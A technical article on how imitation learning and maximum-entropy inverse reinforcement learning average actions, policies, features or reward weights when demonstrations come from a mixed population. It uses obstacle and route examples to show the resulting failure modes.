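# Averaging Rewards and Averaging Actions in Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Mixed Demonstrations

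## Demonstrations, rewards and the places where averaging can happen

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task from recordings of somebody performing it. It suits tasks that people can do but cannot easily specify with a formula, such as merging well onto a busy motorway. The person or program in the recordings is the demonstrator, which many papers call the "expert" or "teacher".

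Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, observe that many imitation learning methods assume a single demonstrator without saying so. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) calls that assumption problematic because real data typically come from a mixed population. When a method built for one demonstrator is given demonstrations from many people, it usually averages something, and what it averages depends on the method.

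### From recorded behaviour to a reward

The usual model of the demonstrator's situation is a Markov decision process. At each moment the world is in some state (for a driver, the car's position and speed and the traffic around it) and the demonstrator takes an action (steer, brake). A transition rule gives the probability of each next state based only on the present state and action. A reward function assigns a number to each state, or to each state-action pair. A path, which most papers call a "trajectory", is the sequence of states and actions in one run. A policy is a rule that assigns to every state either one action or a probability for each possible action. The menu is the set of options or paths open to the demonstrator in a given situation.

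Reinforcement learning starts from the reward and searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward. Demonstrations record states and actions but not rewards, and there are two main ways to learn from them. Behavioural cloning fits a map from states to actions without using a reward, treating each recorded action as the correct output for its state. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for a reward function that explains the recorded behaviour, and a planner can then compute a policy from that reward.

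The difference between a cloned policy and a learned reward shows in situations the demonstrations don't cover. In *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) describe a robot that must cross a city quickly and has some example routes from a skilled driver. A cloned policy may include a right turn at a particular junction but nothing useful about a junction the driver never visited. IRL could instead infer that the driver favours roads with higher speed limits or fewer stop signs, a preference that also applies to streets missing from the recordings. Arora and Doshi (2018) similarly argue in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a small change in the environment can make a learned policy unusable while leaving the reward intact. This portability is a large part of why people want to learn rewards, but it also makes a wrong reward more harmful because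 the error carries over to new situations.

Most of the theory uses a linear reward. A feature is a measured property of a state, action or path, such as minutes saved or collisions, and the reward is a weighted sum of features:

R = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₖφₖ

Here the φ's are the features and the w's are the reward weights. Once the features are fixed, the weights describe the reward completely. Take the features one at a time, add up each along a path, and average over the paths that a policy produces. The result is the policy's feature expectation, μ. (Many papers discount later steps by a factor below 1 when adding up.) Since the weights are constants, they come outside the average, and the expected total reward of a policy is

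V = w₁μ₁ + w₂μ₂ + … + wₖμₖ

Suppose a driving policy saves six minutes per trip on average and causes 0.1 collisions, and a passenger's weights are 1 per minute and −50 per collision. The policy is worth 6 − 5 = 1 to that passenger. Any other policy with the same two averages is also worth 1, even if it drives very differently. This is why several IRL methods aim to match the demonstrator's feature expectation. Gammelli and colleagues give the guarantee that if the learner's feature expectation is within ε of the demonstrator's, and the weight vector has length at most 1, the two policies differ in value by at most ε. This holds even if the learner does not know the weights.

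An IRL method should not need to recover the demonstrator's true reward weights, because the demonstrations do not uniquely determine them. If all weights are zero, every policy is optimal, so zero weights are consistent with any demonstrations. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant also leaves the best policy unchanged. Arora and Doshi list this ambiguity among the primary challenges of IRL. It arises even with one demonstrator, who has one true reward that the data cannot identify. With many demonstrators, there may also be no single true reward to find.

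### An obstacle and a choice of roads

Two small examples are enough to separate the kinds of averaging.

In the obstacle example, a car approaches an obstacle in the middle of the lane. It can pass on the left (displacement −1) or on the right (+1), but if it goes straight (0), it crashes. All the drivers share one reward, which includes a penalty c for a collision and is the same for passing on either side. Displacement could not be the only feature, because any non-zero weight on it would make one side better than the other and rank the crash between them. Half the recorded drivers pass left and half pass right.

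In the route example, drivers choose a road, and each road has two features, speed and safety. Route F is fast, with features (1, 0), and route S is safe, with features (0, 1). Route M is a middle option with features (m, m), where m is between 0 and 1. It may be closed while the demonstrations are recorded and open afterwards. The population is split equally between two types of driver, and drivers of the same type share the same reward weights. Type 1 cares only about speed, with weights (4, 0), and type 2 cares only about safety, with weights (0, 4).

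| Example | Option | Measured properties | Reward to one half of the drivers | Reward to the other half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | Left | displacement −1, no collision | 0 | 0 |
| Obstacle | Straight | displacement 0, collision | −c | −c |
| Obstacle | Right | displacement +1, no collision | 0 | 0 |
| Route | F | speed 1, safety 0 | 4 (type 1) | 0 (type 2) |
| Route | S | speed 0, safety 1 | 0 (type 1) | 4 (type 2) |
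| Route | M | speed m, safety m | 4m (type 1) | 4m (type 2) |

When only F and S are open and everyone takes the road they like best, each of the two data sets contains a hundred recordings, fifty of one kind and fifty of another. Both have two modes, as *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) uses the term, meaning that the actions recorded in one situation fall into separate sets with a gap between them.

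The two splits come from very different preferences. If two drivers from the obstacle recordings, one who went left and one who went right, traded paths, neither would lose anything, because they share one preference that both paths satisfy equally well. If a type 1 driver and a type 2 driver traded roads, each would drop from 4 to 0, and no single set of weights describes what both of them want. We can't distinguish the obstacle drivers' indifference from the route drivers' disagreement just by counting who went where.

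Datres and colleagues name three possible origins for several valid actions in one situation: different styles among the demonstrators, equally good choices, and hidden factors that the observations leave out. In economics, *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) makes a related distinction between randomness that comes from different people choosing differently and randomness within one person, who chooses differently each time the same menu comes up. This distinction only loosely matches the one between indifference and disagreement. For example, fifty drivers who each pass an obstacle on their own habitual side choose differently from one another, but they don't disagree about which side is better.

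Two populations can produce the same totals even when every individual in one behaves differently from every individual in the other. *Irrational Random Utility Models* (2024) considers diners who choose among chicken, steak and frogs' legs. Half rank chicken first and steak second, half rank steak first and chicken second, and everyone ranks frogs' legs last. A population of inconsistent diners can produce the same totals on every menu. For instance, one half could take steak from the full menu and chicken once frogs' legs are removed, while the other half does the reverse.

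Real disagreements are often as simple as the one about routes. *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (Myers, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot that has to put a banana on one of three shelves. The fruit shelf is full, another shelf holds cooked meals and the third holds toys. People differ over which is best, and a robot with a single reward fitted to everyone's preferences is likely to fail. Research on demonstrations from several people with different aims is called multi-intention IRL, as in *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mone and Oliehoek, 2026).

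The same person can also belong to different types at different times. Myers and colleagues point out that a usually timid driver can drive more aggressively when in a hurry, so sorting the recordings by driver would not separate the rewards. Other demonstrators agree about the task but differ in how they like to do it, which puts them somewhere between the obstacle drivers and the route drivers. In *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020) infer the shared goal and the individual strategies together.

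### Four quantities to average

When demonstrations are evenly split, a learner can average the actions, the policies, the feature expectations or the reward weights. These averages give different results.

Averaging the actions in the obstacle example gives (−1 + 1)/2 = 0, the action that causes the crash. Behavioural cloning with a squared-error loss averages actions this way, and the failure occurs on real hardware. *Manipulate by Seeing* (2023) recorded 100 demonstrations of pushing an object past an obstacle to a target, half around the left and half around the right. The cloned policy pushed straight ahead and succeeded in none of 20 trials.

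Averaging policies means choosing between them at random. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) writes such a mixture as βΠ + (1 − β)Ω, where Π and Ω are two policies and β is the share of the first. With β at one half, the car goes left half the time, right half the time, and never straight. Choosing once at the start of a run reproduces whole paths that somebody drove, whereas choosing again at every step could send the car left and then swerve it right. On the roads, choosing once per trip gives F or S, never M, so every trip is one that some demonstrator would have chosen. But a type 1 passenger still ends up on the wrong road half the time. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) instead applies voting methods, such as approval voting and the Borda count, to find a collective policy for people with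 different rewards.

The average feature expectation of the route drivers is (½, ½). The coin between F and S has the same feature expectation, and so does a population in which everybody drives on M, if m is ½. Averaging features therefore discards whether people split between extremes or agreed on the middle, which is the fact that matters most here. It also makes the ε guarantee less useful to each driver. A learner that matches (½, ½) perfectly earns 2 under each type's weights. That equals what the pooled crowd achieves on each scale, but it is half of what each driver got by choosing for themselves.

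Averaging the weights gives (2, 2), under which F and S both earn 2 and M earns 4m. When m exceeds ½, the best policy is to take M every time, even though no demonstrator ranks M first and a coin toss between the demonstrators' policies would never produce it. This is a compromise reward, meaning a single reward fitted to, or built from, several types that matches the preferences of none of them.

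*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) deliberately averages rewards. It takes the arithmetic mean of the stakeholders' weight vectors and justifies this as maximising the sum of their utilities. The method first scales every vector to length 1. Some such step is unavoidable, because choices between roads do not determine the scale of the weights when everybody simply takes the best road. If type 2 held (0, 40) instead of (0, 4), its favourite road would be the same, but the raw mean would be (2, 20) and the compromise would lean heavily towards safety.

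Other methods produce a compromise unintentionally. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) reports a simulated test in which annotators compared a robot's behaviours, rather than demonstrating them, and disagreed about which of two goals it should go to. A standard single reward model averaged over the two goals and was inaccurate. When one group was in the majority, the model learned only that group's preferences. A fitted reward therefore need not equal the arithmetic mean of the rewards behind the data. In the maximum-entropy method, the reward fitted to different drivers' pooled demonstrations depends on the method's assumption that a path's probability is proportional to the exponential of its reward.

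In the obstacle example, averaging the actions steers into the obstacle, but averaging the weights is harmless because all the demonstrators have the same weights. In the road example, averaging the weights causes the problem. The weights (2, 2) rate F and S equally, so when only those two roads are open, they fit the even split in the recordings even though no demonstrator has them. A learner with that reward could send cars down F and S in the right proportions, and its error could go unnoticed until M opens. When does a method avoid averaging the actions but still return a reward that nobody holds?

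## How copying actions directly averages them

Behavioural cloning trains a function until its outputs are close to the recorded actions. The averaging comes from squared error, the most common measure of closeness.

### Why the squared error gives the mean

Take one state in which n drivers chose the displacements a₁, a₂, …, aₙ, and suppose the learner must answer with a single number x. Its mean squared error is

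L(x) = (1/n) Σ (aᵢ − x)²

The slope of L is −(2/n) Σ (aᵢ − x), which is zero only when x equals the average of the recorded actions. The curve opens upwards, so that point is the minimum. A flexible enough function can reach this minimum separately in every state. It then learns the average action given the state, or the conditional mean.

In the obstacle example half the actions are −1 and half are +1, so

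L(x) = ½(−1 − x)² + ½(1 − x)² = 1 + x²

The loss is lowest at x = 0, where it equals 1 and the car drives into the obstacle. Passing on the left or the right, as every real driver did, has a loss of 2. More recordings of the same kind don't help, because they only make the estimate of the mean more precise. An uneven split moves the minimum, but still not to a position any driver chose. With 70 drivers passing on the right and 30 on the left, the mean is 0.4, and whether the car gets through depends on the width of the obstacle.

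Averaging is often useful. If all the drivers pass on the right and their steering differs only by wobbles, the mean cancels the wobbles. But averaging can produce a bad action when some of the actions between the recorded ones are bad, because the squared error doesn't measure whether an action is good. Datres and colleagues give the example of a robot arm that can reach the same point with two quite different sets of joint angles. The average of the two sets may not reach that point.

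Many policies output a probability distribution over actions instead of a single action, most often a Gaussian (a bell curve) with mean m and standard deviation σ. Fitting it by maximum likelihood means choosing m and σ so that the recorded actions are as probable as possible. The average negative log-likelihood is

½ log(2πσ²) + L(m)/(2σ²)

where L is the same squared error as before. Whatever σ is, the best m is again the mean, which is why Shafiullah, Cui and colleagues (2022), in *Behavior Transformers*, treat Gaussian likelihood and squared error as one method. For the obstacle drivers m is 0, and σ comes out at 1 if the learner fits it too. The fitted density is 0.40 at the obstacle and only 0.24 at each of the displacements that drivers chose. If anything within half a unit of the centre is a collision, a car that samples its actions from this policy crashes 38% of the time.

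### Forward and reverse divergence

A Gaussian has one peak and the data have two, so no setting of m and σ fits well. Which bad fit the learner ends up with depends on how it measures the mismatch. Write p(a) for the share of demonstrators who choose action a in some state and q(a) for the learner's probability of choosing it. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares the two distributions, and it comes in two directions:

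forward: Σ p(a) log [p(a)/q(a)]

reverse: Σ q(a) log [q(a)/p(a)]

Both are zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. Maximum-likelihood cloning minimises the forward divergence, because Σ p(a) log p(a) doesn't depend on the learner and the rest is the average negative log-likelihood of the recorded actions. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) shows that the same holds for whole paths. The transition probabilities are the same under either policy, so they cancel in the ratio of path probabilities and leave only the action terms.

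Suppose 49% of drivers pass left, 49% pass right and 2% clip the obstacle. The 2% keeps every logarithm finite. The table compares three candidate policies, using natural logarithms.

| Policy | Left | Straight | Right | Forward divergence | Reverse divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.58 | 0.63 |
| Centred | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.81 | 1.68 |
| Two-sided | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0 | 0 |

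If the learner can only choose between the one-sided and the centred policy, forward divergence picks the centred one, which drives into the obstacle 60% of the time. Reverse divergence picks the one-sided policy. They differ because they weight the log ratios differently, as *f-GAIL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) explains. Forward divergence weights each log ratio by p, so the one-sided policy incurs 0.49 × log(0.49/0.01), or 1.91, for rarely going right as many drivers did. Reverse divergence weights by q, so the centred policy incurs 0.60 × log(0.60/0.02), or 2.04, for often going where almost no driver went.

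Once the policy class includes the two-sided policy, minimizing the divergence in either direction selects it. In *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods*, Arenz and Neumann (2020) make the general point that if the learner can match the demonstrator's distribution exactly, every divergence has the same optimum. Minimizing the forward divergence therefore averages the modes only when the policy class is too narrow to represent both, as the Gaussian class is. Maximum likelihood alone does not cause the averaging, although people sometimes blame it.

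Reverse divergence tends to settle on one mode when the class is narrow, and which one depends on where training starts and how common each mode is. It is also harder to compute than forward divergence, because it averages over the learner's own behaviour and so needs p wherever the learner goes, including places with no recordings. Recordings are enough for the forward direction, which averages over the demonstrators' behaviour. Ke and colleagues point out that a finite sample can't establish which actions the demonstrators would never take, so their algorithm has to minimise an estimate of the divergence.

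### Two early remedies

Ke and colleagues first compared reverse and forward divergence on a problem with one state and three actions, a, b and c. The demonstrator chose a and b equally often and never chose c. The learner could always choose a, always choose b, or follow a random policy that chose a and b with a small probability each and otherwise chose c. They computed the exact divergence for each policy. Minimising reverse divergence selected "always a", except at high noise levels, while minimising forward divergence selected the random policy, which mostly chose c, the action never demonstrated. A second test used a three-by-three grid with an undesirable centre square and demonstrations that went around it on both sides. Minimising reverse divergence again gave a policy that followed one of the two routes, while minimising forward divergence gave one that interpolated between them.

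The tests also covered the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure behind generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a policy to fool a classifier that separates its behaviour from the demonstrator's. In these two problems, it gave the same result as forward divergence. Both problems show the mechanism clearly, though the first is obviously contrived because the learner had no policy that mixed a and b. If such a policy had been available, all three divergences would have agreed.

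The larger experiments provide much less evidence about averaging. Ke and colleagues ran the reverse-divergence method and GAIL on six simulated control tasks, including a hopping and a walking robot. The reverse method reached a higher reward on three tasks and a similar reward on the rest. But the demonstrations came from a policy trained by reinforcement learning and had only one mode. Both algorithms also kept getting stuck, so the experimenters added some of the true reward, which is unavailable in a real imitation problem, to training with a weight of 0.2.

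*ABC* (Hudson, Durugkar and colleagues, 2022) changes the loss used for cloning. Its method, adversarial behavioural cloning, trains a classifier to tell recorded actions from other actions in the same state, then moves the policy's action towards whatever the classifier rates as most like a recorded one. This pulls the action to a peak of the data and away from the mean. In the paper's simplest test, the recorded actions clustered around −1 and 1, and the reward was high only near those values. The adversarial version found a peak, while ordinary cloning predicted −0.07. By the paper's reward formula, an action at either peak earns about 0.98 and an action at −0.07 earns almost nothing.

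Hudson and colleagues then built a navigation task that resembles the obstacle example more closely. A point starts in the bottom left corner and can earn reward in the top left or the bottom right, and entering a square in the centre ends the run. They recorded 1,000 runs to each of the two reward corners. Ordinary cloning scored 758 and 779 when trained on one corner at a time. When trained on all 2,000 runs, every one of them good, it scored 0.22, while the adversarial version scored 758.

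Their last test shows that pooling a competent demonstrator with an incompetent one can ruin a cloned policy even when the data has no second mode. They combined 200 runs by a skilled hopping robot, with an average reward of 639, and 100 runs of random actions. Random actions spread evenly around zero leave the peak of the data where it was but pull the mean towards zero. If they make up a third of the actions recorded in a state, the mean is only two-thirds of the skilled action. The average reward of ordinary cloning fell from 631 to 10, and that of the adversarial version from 622 to 527.

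Both remedies keep a policy that can represent only one mode and are meant to make that mode a good one. Later work has mostly replaced them with policies that can represent several modes.

### Policies that can hold several modes

The simplest way to let a policy represent more distributions over actions is to make the actions discrete. A table of probabilities for left, straight and right can assign half to left, half to right and zero to straight. Shafiullah and colleagues adapt this to continuous actions by grouping the recorded actions into clusters and training a transformer (the type of network behind language models) to predict the probability of each cluster. The network also predicts a small correction for each cluster, and training adjusts only the correction for the cluster that contains the demonstrator's action. To act, the policy samples a cluster from these probabilities and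 adds its correction to the cluster's center, so it never blends two clusters.

In one of their tests, a simulated car had to get around a building after training on a hundred demonstrations, half on each side. The clustered policy went left in 34% of runs and right in 64%, so it kept both modes but not the even split. A squared-error policy went right in 98% of runs and never went left, and it reached the goal just as often. Squared-error cloning therefore doesn't always make the car crash. A slight drift to one side at the fork may be enough to prevent it, because once the car has moved right, most demonstrations from its new position also go right and their mean is a sensible action. On a harder task, in which a robot arm had to push two blocks into two squares in any order, the clustered policy placed both blocks in 71% of runs and the squared-error policy in none.

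Diffusion and flow policies don't use clusters. They draw random numbers from a Gaussian and transform them into an action over a series of steps, so different draws can end in different modes. In the obstacle example, suppose the policy multiplies a draw u by a slope K and clips the result to between −1 and +1. Negative draws send the car left and positive draws send it right. The difficulty is that the map is continuous, so draws near zero land in between. With K = 1, the car ends up within half a unit of the centre 38% of the time, no better than the fitted Gaussian. With K = 10, this falls to 4%.

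Datres and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this trade-off. The number of modes that receive more than a given probability is at most 1 plus a constant times the steepness of the map divided by the gap between modes. A smooth map must either miss modes or send some draws into the gaps. Techniques that stabilise training by keeping the network smooth can therefore make it miss modes.

Latent-variable policies lose modes in another way. During training, an encoder compresses the demonstrated action into a code, and a decoder rebuilds the action from the state and the code. The deployed policy has no demonstrated action to encode, so it draws the code at random. To make this work, training usually penalizes codes that differ from the random ones, with the penalty weighted by β. But telling two equally common modes apart takes one bit of information about the action, and Datres and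 colleagues show that the information in the code can be at most a constant divided by β. If β is too large, the code no longer identifies the mode. ACT, a robot-manipulation method of this type, has a default β of 10, which they expect to produce policies with a single mode.

Their experiments used four simulated navigation tasks with two, four, sixteen and sixteen known modes. The policy saw one image at the start and had to output the entire path. Plain regression produced the invalid average path on all four tasks and never succeeded. A flow policy succeeded in 100% of runs with two modes and 99% with four. On the two tasks with sixteen modes, it reached all or nearly all of them but succeeded in only 47% and 41% of runs, because about half of the draws between modes gave invalid paths.

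On a physical surgical robot that could grasp tissue in two ways, regression again averaged the two and had a 0% success rate. One of the latent-variable policies had collapsed to a single grasp during training and still succeeded 85% of the time, so learning one good grasp was enough to complete the task.

More surprisingly, Datres and colleagues found that five common simulation benchmarks averaged between 1.005 and 1.231 modes at a horizon of 30 steps, and that regression remained competitive with the generative policies on them. They estimated the number of modes by clustering the action sequences that follow similar observations, a method that recovered the known counts in their own tasks almost exactly. They cite concurrent work by Pan and colleagues, who attribute most of the advantage of flow policies on such benchmarks to their step-by-step computation and the noise added in training.

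Some of the older results fit this reading. The benchmark with the estimate of 1.231 is a simulated kitchen that Shafiullah and colleagues also used. Their policy kept 68% of its performance there without the clusters, but only 5% when a simpler network replaced the transformer. The clusters mattered far more for pushing blocks, where removing them left 25%. The average can still be near 1 when a few states contain an important fork. If a tenth of the states have two modes and the rest have one, the average is 1.1. Similarly, a driver who meets one obstacle on a long road spends most of the trip in states with a single sensible action. Anyone using pooled demonstrations should therefore check for forks before deciding that regression is safe.

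### What a perfect copy leaves open

Even if a cloner had none of these defects and reproduced the recorded frequencies exactly, those frequencies can't be used to determine whether demonstrators were indifferent between actions or disagreed about which to take. The training loss can't separate the two either, because the only information it uses from the recordings is how often each action follows each state. Shafiullah and colleagues attribute the variety in the kitchen recordings partly to noise in human movement and partly to what the participants intended, and either can produce a cluster of actions.

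This also matters for policies that settle on one mode. Ke and colleagues argue that copying any single mode is sufficient for many tasks. Their main example is a demonstrator with no clear preference between passing left and right, who loses nothing if the policy always passes left. But they also list differing preferences as a possible source of several modes, and their argument fails in that case. Always taking road F gives type 1 drivers a reward of 4 and type 2 drivers a reward of 0.

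The frequencies on F and S also don't determine what should happen when road M opens. If every driver weighs speed and safety equally and m is above ½, they will all switch to M. If half care only about speed and half only about safety, they will all stay on their current roads. The cloned policy is the same in both cases.

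## What maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning does with pooled demonstrations

A fitted reward can score road M before anyone has driven on it, which a cloned policy cannot do. Maximum-entropy IRL fits a reward to the choices of people who sometimes take a second-best option. In the road example, it can reproduce the pooled drivers' choices exactly with weights that are far from those of either type of driver and from the mean of the two.

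### From matching features to a probability for each path

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start by requiring the learner to match the recordings' feature expectation. Write φ(path) for a path's feature totals and φ̄ for the average of φ over all the recordings. The learner needs a probability P for every path such that

Σ P(path) φ(path) = φ̄

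Many distributions meet this requirement, and some are absurd. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), a companion paper, gives the example of a driver who covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month. A model could match both totals by having the driver avoid interstates and bridges on every trip except one, and drive in circles on the interstate during that trip. To exclude such solutions, the method picks the most evenly spread distribution that still matches the features, which is the one with the highest entropy, −Σ P log P.

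The form of P follows from a standard calculation with Lagrange multipliers. Give each feature constraint a multiplier wᵢ, give the requirement that probabilities sum to 1 a multiplier λ, and maximise

−Σ P log P + Σᵢ wᵢ (Σ P φᵢ − φ̄ᵢ) + λ (Σ P − 1)

Setting the derivative with respect to each path's probability to zero gives −log P − 1 + w·φ + λ = 0, where w·φ is short for w₁φ₁ + … + wₖφₖ. Solving for P,

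P(path) = exp(w·φ(path)) / Z(w)

The partition function Z(w) is the sum of exp(w·φ) over all possible paths, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The exponent w·φ is the path's linear reward, so two paths with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely.

The reward weights therefore enter the derivation as multipliers. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which covers a later variant for stochastic environments, likewise interprets them as penalty weights that enforce the feature constraint. The weights represent someone's preferences only if we also assume that a single demonstrator with those weights chooses paths with these probabilities, and the calculation does not require that assumption.

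Suppose each driver in the road example chooses this way. When F and S are open, a type 1 driver, whose weights are (4, 0), takes F with probability e⁴/(e⁴ + 1), or 98.2%, and takes S by mistake about once in 56 trips. The rate of mistakes determines the scale of the weights, which error-free choices would not. When fitted to type 1 drivers alone, the method correctly recovers a weight difference of log(0.982/0.018), which is 4.

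Because Z sums over whole paths, each path's probability depends on the rewards of all the others. Some earlier methods instead gave a probability to each action in turn, based on the best reward still available after it. Ziebart and colleagues compare the two approaches on three equally good paths from A to B. The maximum-entropy model gives each path a third. The action-based model gives one path 50% and the other two 25% each, because those two share a first step and split its 50%.

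### The gradient, and what pooling averages

To fit the weights, the learner maximises the likelihood of the recordings. Per recording, the log-likelihood is

ℓ(w) = w·φ̄ − log Z(w)

and its slope with respect to the weights is

∇ℓ(w) = φ̄ − Σ P(path) φ(path)

The gradient of the log-likelihood is the demonstrated average of each feature minus the average that the current weights predict. If the recorded drivers drive faster on average than the model predicts, the learner raises the weight on speed, and it stops when the two averages match. The log-likelihood is concave, so the search can't get stuck at a merely local maximum. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, a recent paper, gives the same likelihood and gradient.

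The recordings affect ℓ only through φ̄. Everything else about them, including who made which recording, drops out before fitting starts. If demonstrator k made nₖ of the n recordings and had average features φ̄ₖ, then

φ̄ = Σ (nₖ/n) φ̄ₖ

Maximum-entropy IRL averages feature expectations across pooled demonstrations, and the result can be the same whether people split between extremes or agreed on the middle. Each recording also counts equally, so a driver with twice as many recorded trips as another has twice the influence.

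The fit depends on the recordings only through their average features, even when actions have random outcomes. The 2008 derivation is exact only when every action has a certain outcome, as a turn at a junction does, and it uses an approximation otherwise. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2020) derives the model for random outcomes without the approximation. It finds the path distribution closest, in KL divergence, to the one that the environment's dynamics alone would produce, subject to the same feature constraint. The log-likelihood has an extra term for the transition probabilities, but that term doesn't contain the weights, so it doesn't affect the fit.

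Turning averaged features back into weights is where the fit parts from the mean of the types' weights. Write μ(w) for the feature expectation that weights w produce. With two equally common types, the pooled fit ŵ solves

μ(ŵ) = ½ μ(w₁) + ½ μ(w₂)

where w₁ and w₂ are now the two types' weight vectors. If μ were a straight-line function, ŵ would be the mean of w₁ and w₂. But μ contains exponentials divided by a sum of exponentials, so the learner averages on one side of a curved function and reads off the weights on the other.

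### Two roads

With only F and S open, the probability of F depends on a single number, the weight on speed minus the weight on safety. Call it d. Then

share of F = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), and so d = log(share of F / share of S)

Type 1 has d = +4 and type 2 has d = −4. In an even mixture, F's share is ½(0.982 + 0.018), or exactly one half, so the fitted d is 0. That value would be correct for drivers with no preference between the roads, but every driver here has a strong one.

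The method doesn't even determine a single pair of indifferent weights. Adding the same amount to both weights doesn't change d, so (0, 0), (2, 2) and (50, 50) fit equally well. Snoswell and colleagues present the maximum-entropy solution as unique, but uniqueness requires a set of options varied enough to separate the weights, and two roads aren't enough.

If 70% of the trips come from type 1 and 30% from type 2, F's share is 0.7 × 0.982 + 0.3 × 0.018, or 69.3%, and the fitted d is log(0.693/0.307), or 0.81. The mean of the types' differences is 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 4 = 1.6, about twice as large. A driver with d = 1.6 would take F on 83% of trips, so the mean wouldn't reproduce the recorded share. The fitted 0.81 does reproduce it, but it describes a driver who mildly prefers F and takes S on nearly a third of trips, while every driver in the population takes their preferred route on about 98%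 of trips.

The gap between the fit and the mean depends on how strong the preferences are. The next table keeps the 70/30 mixture and varies only the types' differences.

| Types' differences | Type 1 trips on F | All trips on F | Fitted difference | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.4 and −0.4 | 60% | 54% | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| +1 and −1 | 73% | 59% | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| +4 and −4 | 98% | 69% | 0.81 | 1.60 |
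| +10 and −10 | over 99.9% | 70% | 0.85 | 4.00 |

When preferences are weak, the fit is close to the mean because the curve from d to the share of F is nearly straight around zero. When preferences are strong, the curve is nearly flat. A type 1 driver who already takes F on 98% of trips can hardly take it more often, even if her preference for it grows. The fit then depends mainly on how many drivers prefer F, weighted by their trips. It approaches log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, and making either side's preferences stronger barely changes it.

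### A third road

Suppose there are again equal numbers of each type, and M was open during the recordings with m = 0.4, so its features are (0.4, 0.4). A type 1 driver gives F a reward of 4, M a reward of 1.6 and S a reward of 0. Exponentiating these rewards and dividing each result by the total gives probabilities of 90.2% for F, 8.2% for M and 1.7% for S. Type 2 has the same probabilities with F and S exchanged. The pooled shares are therefore 45.9% for F, 45.9% for S and 8.2% for M.

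A single reward can match those shares exactly, because three shares that sum to 1 leave two numbers free and the reward has two weights. By symmetry the weights are equal. Call each of them w. F and S then have reward w and M has 0.8w, so

log(0.459/0.082) = 0.2w

Solving with unrounded shares gives w = 8.6, so the fitted weights are (8.6, 8.6). The two types have weights (4, 0) and (0, 4), with mean (2, 2). Under the mean weights, 25% of trips would take M, three times the recorded share. The pooled fit matches the recorded shares exactly on these three roads, and new recordings of the same drivers there would only confirm it.

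Suppose the city then replaces M with a better middle road, with features (0.6, 0.6). Under the fitted reward, the new road is worth 10.35 and F and S are worth 8.63 each, so the model predicts that 74% of trips will use the new road. The drivers, whose weights haven't changed, use it on 17% of trips. A planner that picks the road with the highest fitted reward would send everyone down the new road, where each driver would receive 2.4 by their own weights, compared with 4 on their favourite road.

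Now suppose the recordings come from a menu that already included the better middle road, with m = 0.6. The pooled shares are 41.7% on F, 41.7% on S and 16.5% on M. A single reward again reproduces them exactly, this time with fitted weights of (−4.6, −4.6). This reward penalises both speed and safety, although each type values one and is neutral about the other.

The negative weights cause visible errors only when the set of available roads changes. If there is a fourth road with features (0, 0), it is both slow and dangerous. Its fitted reward is 0, compared with −4.6 for F and S and −5.6 for M, so the model predicts that 98% of trips will take it. The actual drivers take it on 1.5% of trips. A planner using the fitted reward would always choose this road, giving every driver an actual reward of 0.

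| Recorded menu | Fitted weights | New road | Trips on it, by the fit | Trips on it, by mean weights (2, 2) | Trips on it, actual drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F, S, M at (0.4, 0.4) | (8.6, 8.6) | (0.6, 0.6) replaces M | 74% | 43% | 17% |
| F, S, M at (0.6, 0.6) | (−4.6, −4.6) | (0, 0) joins the menu | 98% | 4% | 1.5% |

The mean of the true weights also predicts badly on the first new menu, but its errors in both rows are much smaller than the pooled fit's. A learner can't compute that mean from pooled recordings without first knowing the types.

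### Why the sign flips

The drivers and their preferences are identical in the two rows. Only the features of M differ during the recordings, by 0.2 each.

F and S each offer a total of 1 when speed and safety are added together, and M offers 2m. Since the fitted weights are equal, the model can depend only on this total, and

log(share of M / share of F) = (2m − 1)w

In both sets of recordings M is less popular than F, so the left side is negative. When m is 0.4, M offers less in total than the other roads, so a positive w explains why few people take it. When m is 0.6, M offers more in total, but still few people take it. A single driver with a linear reward would behave that way only if speed and safety were drawbacks, so w has to be negative. In fact, neither type of driver uses the total, and a type 1 driver ignores M's safety and compares its speed of 0.6 with F's speed of 1.

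Following the gradient gives the same result. The learner starts with weights of zero, which make every road equally likely. With m = 0.4, choosing roads equally often yields an average of 0.467 of each feature, while the recorded drivers average 0.492, so the learner raises both weights. With m = 0.6, equal choice yields 0.533 and the drivers average 0.517, so the learner lowers both weights. The sign of a fitted weight shows whether the demonstrators collected more or less of that feature than expected from the rest of the menu and the other weights. For a single demonstrator who fits the model, the sign is a sound guide to what the demonstrator wants.

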